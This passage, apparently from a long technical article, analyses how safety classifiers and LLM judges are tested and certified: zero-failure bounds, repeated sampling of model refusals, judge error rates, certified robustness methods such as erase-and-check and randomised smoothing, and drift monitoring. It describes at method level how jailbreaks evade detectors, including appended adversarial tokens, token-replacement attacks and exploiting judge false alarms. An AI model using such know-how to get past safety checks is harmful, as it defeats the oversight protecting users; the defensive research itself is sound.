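| Metamorphic test | Verdicts on a text and a changed version | No | Only a minimum error rate | Yes | No |
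| Attacks kept out of training | Verdict and label on disguised texts | No | No | No | For the attacks in the set |
| Adaptive red team | Verdict and label on texts chosen after earlier verdicts | No | No | No | Yes, but only an upper limit |

### What a test without failures proves

Suppose a classifier catches all n harmful texts in a test. If its true miss rate is p and the texts are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who wants 95% confidence rules out every p for which that chance is below 5%. The largest remaining value is

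p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 100 texts without a miss, the true rate could still be 3%. After 1,000, it could be 0.3%. To show that a classifier misses less than one harmful text in a thousand, a tester needs about 3,000 of them and no miss. If the classifier misses one, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and with two misses it is 6.3/n. (A two-sided 95% interval has a higher upper end, which probably explains the 1.3% that Waibl and colleagues gave for 300 prompts without a false alarm.)

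A bound on the miss rate applies only to the population of texts the tester sampled. If someone sends one harmful text 1,000 times and the classifier always flags it, the chance of a miss on that text is probably below 0.3%. The classifier might still miss every copy of a second harmful text.

Similar texts cause a milder form of the same problem. Suppose a test set contains 100 harmful requests and nine paraphrases of each, 1,000 texts in all. If the verdicts within a group have a correlation of ρ, the set is worth roughly

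n / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent texts, where k is the size of a group. With k = 10 and ρ = 0.8, that is 122. The upper bound after a test without misses is then about 2.5%, rather than 0.3%. Messages from one conversation also depend on each other, so 200 conversations of five messages each may be worth little more than 200 trials.

The bound doesn't apply to an adaptive red team. Its members choose their inputs, so their attempts are not a random sample of what a later attacker will try. A thousand failed attempts don't show that the next attacker's chance of success per attempt is below 0.3%.

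### Dividing a fixed budget

Suppose a developer can afford 3,000 runs and has to choose between many different harmful prompts and many repeats of each. With M prompts and K runs of each, the variance of the estimated miss rate is

τ²/M + v/(MK).

Here τ² measures how much the chance of a miss differs between prompts, and v is the average of p(1 − p), the noise within a prompt. Because MK is fixed at 3,000, the split between M and K affects only the first term, and using more prompts always makes the estimate more precise.

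In this example, the classifier always catches 90% of harmful prompts, always misses 8%, and decides the remaining 2% as if by a coin flip. The true miss rate is therefore 9%, τ² is 0.0769 and v is 0.005. The table gives the approximate 95% margin of error and the number of coin-flip prompts on which the tester would see both verdicts.

| Different prompts | Runs of each | Margin for the miss rate | Unstable prompts exposed, on average |
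|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 | ±1.0 points | 0 |
| 1,500 | 2 | ±1.4 points | 15 |
| 1,000 | 3 | ±1.7 points | 15 |
| 300 | 10 | ±3.1 points | 6 |
| 30 | 100 | ±9.9 points | 0.6 |

For a fixed total number of runs, running each prompt once gives the best estimate of the miss rate but can't reveal instability. Running each prompt two or three times reveals the largest number of unstable prompts, whatever their chance of a miss. With more runs per prompt, the tester becomes surer about each one but tests too few prompts.

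Good harmful prompts are often harder to obtain than runs. If a new labelled prompt costs as much as c runs, the best number of repeats for estimating the miss rate is

K = √(c × v / τ²).

In the example, even a prompt that costs as much as 100 runs justifies only two or three repeats. A system whose answers vary more from run to run would justify more repeats, because v would be larger.

### Repeated sampling of language models

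Two studies sent the same harmful requests many times to language models that draw their answers at random. Both measured whether the models refused, not whether a safety classifier flagged the requests, so their rates don't apply to classifiers.

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) gave 876 harmful prompts to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered each prompt 20 times, with five seeds at each of four temperatures. A language model labelled every response as a refusal, partial help or compliance. Depending on the model, 18–28% of the prompts got more than one label across the 20 responses. The next table shows how often the label varied among the five responses at a single temperature.

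| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 12.0% | 9.2% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 17.6% | 15.4% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 18.6% | 20.1% |
| 1 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 18.4% | 22.8% |

Some of this variation was between refusals and partial help. When Larsen counted partial help as a refusal, the average share of prompts whose labels varied across the 20 responses fell from 24.9% to 11.4%. Instability also varied by topic. A prompt was unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 responses had the same label. By this measure, 89% of the 112 requests for copyrighted text were unstable, compared with none of the 15 prompts about self-harm.

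Larsen recommends one response per prompt at a temperature of 0, three at low temperatures and more at higher ones. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single response matched the majority label of the five responses 98.7% of the time at a temperature of 0 and 90.3% at a temperature of 1. The majority label, which Larsen calls the ground truth, shows only what the model usually does. If a model complies three times out of 20, the majority label is "refusal", and a single refusal counts as a correct measurement.

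Three compliant responses out of 20 matter more than the other 17 to someone who keeps trying. At least one response complied in 454 of the 3,504 combinations of prompt and model. In half of those 454, the expected number of attempts until the model complied was two or fewer.

Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, tested four models on 90 prompts, five from each of 18 risk categories. At a temperature of 0, each model answered each prompt 100 times. Broadwater treated every response as an independent trial with a fixed chance of failure, but warned that responses from the same service may be correlated, which would make the calculated uncertainty too small.

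Broadwater's main example compares Gemma 3N with gpt-oss-20b. In a test with three responses per prompt, their safety scores were almost the same, at 0.978 and 0.989 out of 1. With 100 responses per prompt, Gemma failed 19.5% of the time and gpt-oss 7.8%. Broadwater concludes that the three-response test missed a large difference.

The number of repeats can't explain this gap, because averaging three responses per prompt gives the same expected score as averaging 100, only with more noise. Applying Broadwater's scoring rule to the 100 responses gives scores of 0.876 for Gemma and 0.924 for gpt-oss. Chance is unlikely to explain how far both are from the short test's scores, so something else probably differed between the tests, perhaps how the responses were graded.

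Running each prompt more times does lower the share of prompts without any failure. If a model fails on a prompt 2% of the time, there is a 94% chance of seeing no failures in three runs but only a 13% chance in 100. Broadwater found fewer prompts without failures in the longer test for all four models, as expected.

Broadwater also converts the failure rates into expected failures per 100,000 queries, about 19,500 for Gemma and 7,800 for gpt-oss. These estimates would be realistic only if all of a service's queries resembled the 90 test prompts.

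### The grader is also a classifier

In both studies, a language model decided which responses counted as failures. Tests of safety classifiers often depend on such a judge too. To test an output classifier, testers need labels for which responses are harmful, and to score an attack on a whole system, they need to know whether the answer that got through was harmful. When there are thousands of responses, they usually have a language model or a guard model make these judgments.

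The judge has its own miss rate m_J and false-alarm rate f_J. If a fraction a of attacks really succeeds, the reported success rate is

r = a(1 − m_J) + (1 − a)f_J.

Suppose 2% of attacks succeed, and the judge misses 10% of harmful responses and flags 5% of harmless ones. The measured success rate is then 6.7%, and 73% of the measured successes are false. A tester who knows both error rates can calculate the true success rate from the measured one, but only if those error rates hold for the responses in this test.

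Larsen's data show how much the choice of judge matters. Two judges, Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled the same 35,005 responses and agreed on 89.1% of them. However, most of the responses were refusals, so two judges who assigned labels at random in the same proportions would already agree on about 71%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the largest possible agreement beyond chance:

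κ = (0.891 − 0.712) / (1 − 0.712) = 0.62.

On the same set of responses, Claude labeled 2,915 as compliance and Llama labeled 1,955, so using Claude as the judge produced almost 50% more recorded safety failures.

A judge model can also give different labels to identical text. At a temperature of 0, Qwen2.5 7B gave five identical responses to each of 154 prompts, but the Claude judge, which ran at a temperature of 1, labelled the responses inconsistently for nine of those prompts. A tester could avoid this inconsistency by labelling each distinct text once and reusing the label.

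The definition of failure can affect results more than the model that applies it. In Broadwater's study, Gemma failed 4.3 times as often as gpt-oss when only harmful responses counted as failures. The ratio rose to 11.4 when missing refusals also counted, because Gemma often discussed a harmful request without clearly refusing it. It fell to 2.5 when incoherent text was added as well, because gpt-oss produced much more of it than Gemma did.

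### An audit of four judges

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, compares automatic judges with people on responses to attacks. The researchers took 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark, and used five attack methods on four language models. StrongREJECT, an automatic judge, scored every response, and people then labelled 6,642 of those it rated harmful. They used a scale from 1 (explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a response counted as harmful if it was labelled 3 (partial compliance) or higher.

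People checked 6,642 of the responses StrongREJECT had flagged and considered only 1,437 (22%) harmful, so StrongREJECT was wrong about nearly four in five of them. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless responses.)

The researchers then tested four other judges: Aegis-Guard, JailJudge, Llama Guard 3 and the HarmBench classifier. They used 2,746 of the responses, half of them harmful, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The HarmBench classifier correctly classified only 45% of the responses that Llama 3.1 8B gave to the plain requests, and 58% of those from a larger Gemma model. Changing the threshold for calling a response harmful would hardly have helped. On the Llama model's responses, JailJudge had a ROC-AUC between 0.48 and 0.64, depending on the attack.

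These results seem to contradict earlier validations, in which judges agreed well with people. The selection of responses may explain much of the difference. For these results, people labelled only texts that StrongREJECT had already flagged, which removed most of the plain refusals that any judge would recognise. If an attack produces 9,000 plain refusals and 1,000 difficult responses, a judge that classifies every refusal correctly and guesses on the difficult responses is 95% accurate overall but only 50% accurate on the difficult ones.

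The paper's claim that judges are barely better than a coin flip therefore holds only for the responses selected here. But those responses determine an attack's reported success, because researchers count the ones a judge has flagged. Because of this selection, the audit also can't show how many harmful responses StrongREJECT missed.

The labellers counted a response as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if the instructions it gave wouldn't work. A judge that assessed practical danger would get those cases wrong by these labels.

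### How attacks profit from judges' errors

Many evaluations count an attack as successful if the judge flags at least one response. This favours attacks that make many attempts. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, it has a 63% chance of flagging at least one of 100 independent harmless responses, which would count as a success. One attack in the audit made up to 10,000 attempts per request. In one comparison, it had the highest reported success rate of any method, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each rate by the share of flags that people had confirmed.

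The researchers recommend collecting several flagged responses per request instead of stopping at the first. They also propose ReliableBench, a set of the 41 requests on which the four judges did best. Restricting the test to these requests raised the judges' average accuracy to 70%, from 57% in the text or 53% in a figure caption. Some of this gain may be luck, because the researchers selected the requests using the same accuracy results they then reported. A benchmark of easily judged requests also leaves out the harms that judges find hardest to recognise.

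Adding judges didn't solve the problem. For several kinds of request, the four judges agreed almost unanimously but were mostly wrong. The researchers also measured each judge's accuracy on the responses that the other three had all judged wrongly. If the judges' errors were independent, accuracy would have stayed about the same, but for three of the four judges it fell from 51–59% to 17–30%.

### Judges that contradict themselves and each other

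Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (May 2026) examined LLM judges without human labels in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*. They had GPT-4o mini answer 356 requests, 300 about automated decisions or advice in regulated fields such as finance and 56 about more obvious harms such as violence. They translated the requests and responses into five languages and asked six language models, among other things, whether each response was safe. This is a metamorphic test of the judges, since translation should not change their verdicts.

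The table shows how often each judge gave the same answer across languages, along with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance:

α = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance.

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce.

| Judge | Advice and decisions: same answer | Alpha | Violence and similar: same answer | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
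| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.3% | 0.46 | 94.7% | 0.80 |
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | – | 84.6% | 0.50 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.0% | 0.58 | 93.8% | 0.76 |
| Command A | 98.7% | 0.09 | 94.6% | 0.37 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98.1% | 0.51 | 97.4% | 0.79 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 98.8% | 0.29 | 95.5% | 0.75 |

On advice and decisions, Command A gave the same answer across languages 98.7% of the time, but its alpha was close to zero. It gave one answer to almost every response, so its answers would have matched about 98.5% of the time by chance. When it gave the rarer answer in one language, it seldom repeated it in another. Claude Haiku's answers differed between languages more often, but its alpha was higher because it used both answers and drew many of the same distinctions between responses in different languages. GPT-4o mini gave a single answer throughout, so its alpha is undefined.

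When one answer is very rare, a handful of responses can change alpha a lot, which is why Vishnubhotla and colleagues report both figures. The judges ran at their default temperatures, so random sampling may have caused some of the disagreement.

The judges disagreed with each other as well. When Llama and Gemma sorted the English requests about advice and decisions into safe, dual-use and unsafe, Llama rated 81% as safe. Gemma rated only 13% as safe and most of the rest as dual-use. Haiku rated most of the responses to these requests as unsafe, on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice, while the other judges rated most of them as safe. Nobody can determine which judge made the errors without a written policy on such advice.

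### Checking the grader

A tester can also measure a classifier against a stronger one. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) did this at Anthropic in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, testing a method in which Claude assesses each conversation right after responding. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones. The 78% measures agreement with the stronger classifier, so it excludes harmful conversations that both missed or that only the new method found. Zhang and colleagues report that the new method did uncover large-scale misuse that other methods had missed.

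Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), a November post, offers advice based on the company's own tests. It warns that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it". Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports that the company recommends checking AI graders against human experts, reporting statistical uncertainty and documenting the set-up so others can reproduce the results. The company also recommends measuring both compliance with harmful requests and refusals of harmless ones, because a model that refuses everything would otherwise look safe.

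Anthropic's post is about language models, but most of this applies equally to classifiers, including the advice to test whole conversations. Anthropic points out that people often obtain harmful information by escalating gradually, and a classifier that judges each message separately may flag none of them.

Checking a grader properly takes many human labels. To measure a false-alarm rate of about 5% to within one percentage point, people have to label roughly 1,800 harmless responses. If the rate changes with the attack and the model, as *A Coin Flip for Safety* found for accuracy, they have to repeat the labeling for each combination.

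Checking only the results that matter for the decision takes less work. If a judge reports 40 successful attacks, people can read all 40 and remove the false ones. To find attacks the judge missed, they can read a random sample of the responses it passed. If they read 300 and none is harmful, the 3/n bound puts the harmful share at no more than about 1%. If the judge passed 10,000 responses, that could still include up to about 100 successful attacks.

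## Proofs that cover a whole region of inputs

A test checks a classifier only on the inputs that someone has chosen. A certificate is a proof that the verdict is right for every input in a stated region. If the region is the set S(x) of permitted changes from the formula for adversarial robustness, the certificate establishes, without trying them one by one, that

V(x′) = y(x) for every x′ in S(x).

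*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) distinguishes exact certification methods from conservative ones. An exact method either proves that no permitted change to an input would alter the classifier's verdict or establishes that such a change exists. A conservative method may fail to certify an input even when no such change exists, so a missing certificate is not evidence of a weakness.

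### Choosing a region of text

For images, researchers usually define the region as all pictures whose pixels differ slightly from the original, because such changes don't affect what the picture shows. Text has no equivalent region, because changing one word can reverse the meaning, as when "never mix these products" becomes "always mix these products", while a faithful paraphrase may share almost no words with the original.

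*S-GBT* (2026) defines the region as every sentence made by replacing words in the input with synonyms. If each of 20 words has eight synonyms, the region contains 9²⁰ sentences, or about 10¹⁹, far too many to test. But the method treats a word's nearest neighbours in embedding space as its synonyms, and these can include words with the opposite meaning, so the region may contain texts with a different correct label.

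Other methods define the region by limiting the number of changes to the input. *CluCERT* (2025) certifies up to a given number of changed words, and *AdaptDel* (2025) up to a given number of edits (insertions, deletions and substitutions). These regions are easy to define, but they too include inputs whose meaning has changed and leave out most paraphrases.

A region can also be a shape in embedding space, where texts with similar meanings tend to lie close together. *NLP Verification* (2024) reports that boxes around the embeddings of similar sentences are imprecise, and that regions small enough to avoid this problem contain almost no real sentences.

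### A box around known harmful texts

*Beyond Red-Teaming* uses boxes in embedding space to check whether a classifier flags everything that resembles known harmful texts. The researchers compute the embeddings of many such texts and record the lowest value lᵢ and the highest value uᵢ of each coordinate. These limits define a box that contains all the embeddings. The lowest z anywhere in the box is

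z_min = Σ min(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ) + b.

Each coordinate contributes its own term to z, so z reaches its minimum over the box, z_min, when every coordinate takes the value that makes its term smallest. The score rises with z, so if the score at z_min is above the threshold, the classifier flags every point in the box.

Suppose w = (2, −1) and b = 0, with x₁ between 0.5 and 1.5 and x₂ between −1 and 1. The term 2x₁ has a minimum of 1, at x₁ = 0.5, and the term −x₂ has a minimum of −1, at x₂ = 1. Their sum is therefore at least 0, which gives a minimum score of 0.5. At a threshold of 0.4, this proves that the classifier flags every input in the box. At 0.6 the proof fails, because the classifier does not flag the corner (0.5, 1).

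The researchers trained three classifiers, based on the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, and built the boxes from 10,000 harmful exchanges in ToxiGen. They rotated the coordinates to make each box fit more tightly. Rotating w too leaves the scores unchanged. They tried one box around all the texts, then smaller boxes around clusters of similar texts.

Neither version produced a certificate for any of the three classifiers, even though the Llama classifier had a ROC-AUC of 0.9937. The result was the same whether the threshold was the one with the smallest m + f or the lowest score of any harmful text in a test set. The paper reports the smaller boxes only as a group, so some of them may have passed individually.

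### Why the boxes failed

The single box could not have passed because it contains all 10,000 texts, some of which scored below every threshold the researchers used. The lowest scores were 0.070 with BERT, 0.002 with GPT-2 and 0.003 with Llama. The researchers correctly cite these scores as evidence that the failures are real and not just a product of the geometry, but sorting the scores would have revealed the same failures without a proof.

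Some of these misses may also depend on what the label refers to. In one of the two published examples, the prompt is a list of sexist statements, but the model's reply is harmless rambling about news articles.

Even without the low-scoring texts, a single box would probably have failed because of its corners. Suppose an embedding has 768 coordinates that vary independently and contribute equally to z. Among 10,000 texts, the lowest z would be about 3.9 standard deviations below the average. Each coordinate's extreme would also be about 3.9 standard deviations from that coordinate's average, but the worst corner combines all 768 extremes. Its z would be √768 times as far from the average as the lowest text's, or about 107 standard deviations. Real coordinates are not independent or equally important, so this figure is only illustrative. Still, a corner can be far from any real text, and the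 researchers could not translate failing points back into words.

The smaller boxes are harder to interpret because the clustering method can leave out unusual texts, and the paper doesn't report whether the lowest-scoring texts were in a cluster. Those boxes may have failed because of texts the classifier actually missed or because of corners that contain no texts.

A certificate would have had limited value anyway. The single box for Llama contained only 23% of the harmful texts held back for testing, so a proof about the box would not have applied to the rest. The box for GPT-2 contained 83% of the harmful test texts but also roughly half of the harmless ones, so a certificate for it would have guaranteed that the classifier flags those harmless texts.

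The proof also covers only the classifier's last layer. It starts from the embedding, so it can't show that the embedding of a reworded or disguised harmful message falls inside the box.

### Bell curves instead of boxes

The researchers also tried a softer description of harm, a Gaussian mixture. This fits one or more multidimensional bell curves to the harmful embeddings, which gives the empty corners almost no weight. Because z is a weighted sum of the coordinates, each of these curves becomes an ordinary bell curve for z, with a mean m and a standard deviation s. The share of that curve above the threshold t is

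1 − Φ((z_t − m) / s),

where z_t is the value of z at the threshold and Φ(a) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a. Averaging over the curves, weighted by their size, gives the certified coverage. The table compares it with the results on 100 harmful and 100 harmless test items. The counts in the last two columns follow from the published accuracy, precision and recall.

| Classifier | Threshold | Certified coverage | Harmful items caught, of 100 | Harmless items flagged, of 100 |
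|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 90% | 85 | 25 |
| GPT-2 | 0.15 | 98% | 100 | 83 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 | 80% | 100 | 3 |
| BERT | 0.48 | 55% | 86 | 6 |
| BERT | 0.13 | 100% | 100 | 59 |

BERT's coverage rose from 55% to 100% when the researchers lowered the threshold, but the classifier then flagged 59 of the 100 harmless items. Its precision, the share of flags that are correct, was only 0.63 even on this balanced set. The coverage changed so much because the fitted curve for BERT is centred on a score of about 0.5, next to the original threshold.

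The coverage figures don't fit the test results well. Llama caught all 100 harmful items, but its certified coverage was 80%. If it caught only 80% of such texts, the chance of catching 100 out of 100 would be about two in ten billion. Either the curves describe the harmful embeddings poorly or the test items were easier than the 10,000 texts used to fit the curves. The coverage calculation is exact for the fitted curves, but an operator needs to know the coverage for real messages.

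The lower thresholds for BERT and GPT-2 are also less safe than they appear. The researchers set them at the lowest score among only 100 harmful items. By the 1/(n + 1) rule for such thresholds, about 1% of similar texts should score lower, or roughly 100 of the 10,000. BERT's coverage of 100% is rounded, so up to 50 of the 10,000 could score below its threshold of 0.13. The known harmful text that scores 0.070 is also below that threshold.

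### Following a change through the network

Thapliyal (2026), in *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models*, starts the proof earlier, at the embeddings of the individual words. The classifier in the proof reads a text word by word and keeps a list of numbers, the state x, which it updates by

x_t = A x_{t−1} + B u_t,

where u_t is the embedding of word t and A and B are learned tables of weights. An attacker may change every number in every word embedding by up to δ. The proof tracks a box around all the states that could result. At each word, A multiplies the half-width of the box by at most ‖A‖, the largest sum of absolute weights in any row, and the new word adds at most δ‖B‖. If ‖A‖ is below 1, the half-width never exceeds

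δ‖B‖ / (1 − ‖A‖),

however long the text is. With ‖A‖ = 0.9, that is ten times δ‖B‖. If ‖A‖ is above 1, the bound grows with every word, until the box contains states with both verdicts and the proof fails.

Thapliyal trained a small classifier on toxic comments, with and without a penalty that keeps ‖A‖ below 1. At δ = 0.0001, the proof succeeded for 59% of the correctly classified comments with the penalty and 41% without it, though one passage in the paper gives 68% instead of 59%. At δ = 0.001, the figures were 26% with the penalty and 0.3% without it. A typical typo moves a word's embedding by much more than 0.0001, so a proof at that radius doesn't generally cover a single misspelt word.

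The proof applies only to this toy classifier. Thapliyal's larger detector for harmful prompts has no certificate. Attacks that replaced individual tokens got 93% of plainly worded harmful requests past the larger detector when the attacker could see its scores, and all of them when the attacker had its weights.

A logistic regression on the average of the word embeddings separated harmful from harmless prompts better than the larger detector, with a ROC-AUC of 1.0 on three benchmarks against 0.947–0.993. Thapliyal writes that the regression can't provide a certificate at any radius, but this seems to be a mistake. If no number in any word embedding changes by more than δ, no number in their average does either, so z changes by at most

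δ × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|).

If z is further than that from the decision threshold, the verdict cannot change. An operator could therefore get this kind of certificate without accepting worse detection.

### Majority votes over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing avoids tracking changes through the network, so it works with classifiers of any size and design. The software adds random noise from a bell curve with standard deviation σ to every number in the input, classifies many such copies and returns the majority verdict. Suppose a share p of all possible noisy copies gets the majority verdict. Cohen and colleagues proved that no change to the input shorter than

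R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

can alter the majority. Φ⁻¹ is the reverse of Φ, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28, because 90% of a standard bell curve lies below 1.28. At σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the certified radius is 0.64. If p rises to 0.99, it is 1.16.

The proof looks for the classifier that would suffer most from a change of length r. This turns out to be one with a straight boundary at right angles to the change. For this worst case, the share of copies with the original verdict falls from p to

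Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ),

which stays above one half as long as r is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). Any other classifier with the same p loses less.

If the classifier is linear, smoothing adds nothing. With a threshold of 0.5, the distance from an embedding h to the boundary is exactly |w·h + b| / |w|, and smoothing certifies the same radius. In the earlier example, the centre of the box is (1, 0), where z is 2. Since w has length √5, the boundary is 2/√5, or about 0.89, away.

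Certifying a larger radius requires more noise (a higher σ), which obscures the input and so lowers accuracy. On the image collection ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified the correct answer within a radius of 0.5 for 49% of images at σ = 0.25, where overall accuracy was 67%. For a radius of 3, they needed σ = 1 and certified only 12%, and overall accuracy fell to 44%.

### Random copies and repeatable verdicts

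The software can't test every possible noisy copy, so it estimates p from a sample and uses a cautious lower bound. If 90 of 100 copies agree, the lower bound at 99.9% confidence is about 0.78, and the radius at σ = 0.5 shrinks from 0.64 to about 0.38. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies per certificate, which took 110 seconds for one ImageNet picture. A verdict without a certificate took 0.15 seconds with 100 copies, but the software abstained on 12% of pictures because the vote was too close. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%.

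Smoothing uses randomness to obtain robustness, but the ideal smoothed classifier is deterministic, because the majority over all possible copies is fixed for each input. The verdict a user receives comes from a sample of those copies, so it is reproducible only up to sampling error. Two samples of 100 copies will almost certainly have the same majority if p is 0.9, but will often differ if p is 0.51, unless the software abstains. Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker can make the software abstain often by moving an input close to a tied vote.

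Fixing the random seed makes the verdicts repeatable, and in experiments by Lucas and colleagues it left smoothing about as robust as before. But the formal guarantee assumes that the noise is independent of the input, so the guarantee doesn't strictly hold against an attacker who knows the seed and searches for an input that defeats the noisy copies it generates.

### Erasing what an attacker may have added

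*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) introduced the first certified filter for harmful prompts, erase-and-check. It addresses attacks that append up to d tokens to a harmful request. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and d = 20, there are about 10⁹⁰ possible additions, and erase-and-check covers all of them with 21 checks. It removes up to 20 tokens from the end of the prompt, one at a time, and runs an ordinary safety classifier on the original and every shortened version. It flags the prompt if the classifier flags any of these versions.

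If an attacker has added seven tokens, the version with seven tokens erased is the original request. So if the classifier flags the original request, the method flags every extended version. The certified detection rate is therefore the classifier's detection rate on harmful requests without additions, and it is the same for every attack of this kind. Kumar and colleagues measured this rate at 92% with Llama 2 on 520 requests and 100% with DistilBERT, a small trained classifier, on 120.

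The 100% applies only to the 120 requests tested. By the 3/n rule, the true miss rate on similar requests could still be as high as 2.5%. The classifier had also trained on other requests from the same collection.

The guarantee does not cover false alarms. Each additional check is another chance to flag a harmless prompt, and a shortened prompt can seem more harmful than the full one. Removing the end of "How do I kill a Python process?" leaves "How do I kill". Kumar and colleagues therefore included shortened harmless prompts in DistilBERT's training data. With up to 20 tokens erased, the method passed 98% of harmless prompts with DistilBERT and 97% with Llama 2.

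The number of checks rises steeply if the attacker may insert tokens anywhere in the prompt. For a prompt of 20 tokens and up to six insertions, the method must check more than 60,000 shortened versions. In the experiments with DistilBERT, the average time per prompt rose from 0.32 seconds for two insertions to 28 seconds for six. Checking a random 30% of the shortened versions still detected over 90% of prompts from one attack that targets the end of the prompt, but this sampling method has no certificate.

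Erase-and-check also assumes that the prompt still contains the original request in full, so it has no guarantee against an attacker who rewords or translates the request. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) distinguishes establishing a guarantee under stated assumptions from justifying reliance on it in an application. The proof alone doesn't justify relying on erase-and-check for a public chatbot, where users can write anything.

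### Smoothing text by deleting words

Later methods adapt smoothing to text, so they also cover changes to the request itself. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) notes that bell-curve noise isn't well defined for text, which consists of separate words, so its method removes random parts of the user's query instead. The method leaves the operator's fixed template around the query intact because the attacker controls only the query.

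The certificate for deletion follows from a simple argument. Suppose the software deletes each word with probability q, and a share p of the shortened copies gets a flag. An attacker now replaces r words. With probability q^r, the software deletes all the replaced words, and the remaining copy is one that the original message could also have produced. The share of flags therefore falls by at most 1 − q^r, and the majority verdict stays the same if

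p − (1 − q^r) > 0.5.

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) uses a bound of this form. With q = 0.9 and p = 0.95, the left side is 0.54 for five replaced words and 0.48 for six, so the certificate covers up to five. But each copy keeps only about ten words of a 100-word message and one word of a ten-word message, which is rarely enough to recognise harm. *AdaptDel* therefore varies the deletion rate with the length of the text.

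A certificate that a classifier will still flag a harmful request after any five words are replaced covers even the replacements that make the request harmless. The classifier would have to flag these too, so a larger radius, meaning more replaced words, isn't always better for text.

*Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) uses smoothing to protect whole language models, including those customers can only query. Such methods need a lot of computation because every verdict requires many runs. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* proposes substitute certificates that need less computation. Their guarantee holds on average over many inputs, so an individual input that receives one may not be robust.

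### Certifying a miss rate

Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails*, certify a limit on the miss rate for future messages from the same source as a labelled sample, without defining a region of inputs. Their classifier is a general language model with a system prompt that specifies what to block. They generate several prompts and calculate an upper bound on the miss rate of each. Among the prompts whose bound is below the limit, they choose the one that blocks the fewest harmless messages.

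This extends the 3/n rule to a choice among several candidate prompts. With 20 candidates, one may do well on the sample by luck, so each has to pass a stricter test. To certify a miss rate below 5% with 95% confidence, a single prompt must catch all of 59 harmful examples, and each of 20 candidates must catch all of 117.

The problem is worse if the search repeatedly uses the certification results to improve the prompts, because the prompts may then fit chance features of those examples. Jawad and colleagues' second procedure keeps the bound valid by giving the search only restricted information about the sample. On four datasets covering attacks on a model's instructions and leaks of confidential information, the selected prompts consistently stayed within the limit on separate test data.

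Unlike the certificates for regions, this certificate allows some misses, which an attacker can look for. The operator also has to renew it with new labelled examples after a provider's update or when attackers adopt a new disguise.

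## Detecting failures while the classifier is in use

A safety classifier that starts to miss more harmful messages still returns verdicts in the usual format, with no error message. Leong notes that even a fall in accuracy from 95% to 80% gives no signal until correct labels arrive, which live services rarely get in real time. Operators can replay old inputs, watch the scores or label fresh samples, but each check misses failures that another could find.

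### Why failures stay silent

Logs of live traffic record inputs, scores and verdicts, but not correct labels. The labels that arrive later are a skewed sample. Users who think a block was wrong may appeal, which reveals false alarms, but someone who got harmful instructions because the classifier missed the request has no reason to report it.

The logged figures can't replace labels. A classifier with perfectly repeatable verdicts also repeats its misses, and its confidence can stay high while its verdicts get worse, as in the simulated embedding drift described earlier. The block rate can also stay flat as misses increase. Sandoval and Topcu (2026) point out in *Regime-Conditional Verification* that harmful messages the classifier misses appear as passed traffic. If a service blocks 10,000 of a million messages and then receives 1,000 more harmful ones that all pass, its block rate falls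 only from 1% to 0.999%.

In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) used labels to measure how a jailbreak detector's performance declined over time. They trained the detector on the first month of a dataset of jailbreaks and harmless prompts from 2023, then left it unchanged. Its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months. The researchers sampled some of the jailbreaks by popularity from a website where people shared them, so the decline in a real service could be faster or slower.

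| Check | What the operator compares | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of fixed inputs | Today's scores and stored scores for the same inputs | Changes in the classifier or the software around it | New kinds of messages |
| Score distribution | Recent scores and earlier scores | Changes in traffic that move many scores | Harmful messages that score like harmless ones |
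| Labelled sample | Verdicts and fresh human labels | Loss of accuracy | Failures too rare to appear in the sample |

### Replaying fixed inputs

For a replay check, the operator stores a set of messages with their scores and sends them through the live system every day. The inputs never change, so a different score must come from the classifier, the hardware or the surrounding software. The set should include long harmful messages, which could also reveal missing scores, such as those caused by a low token limit.

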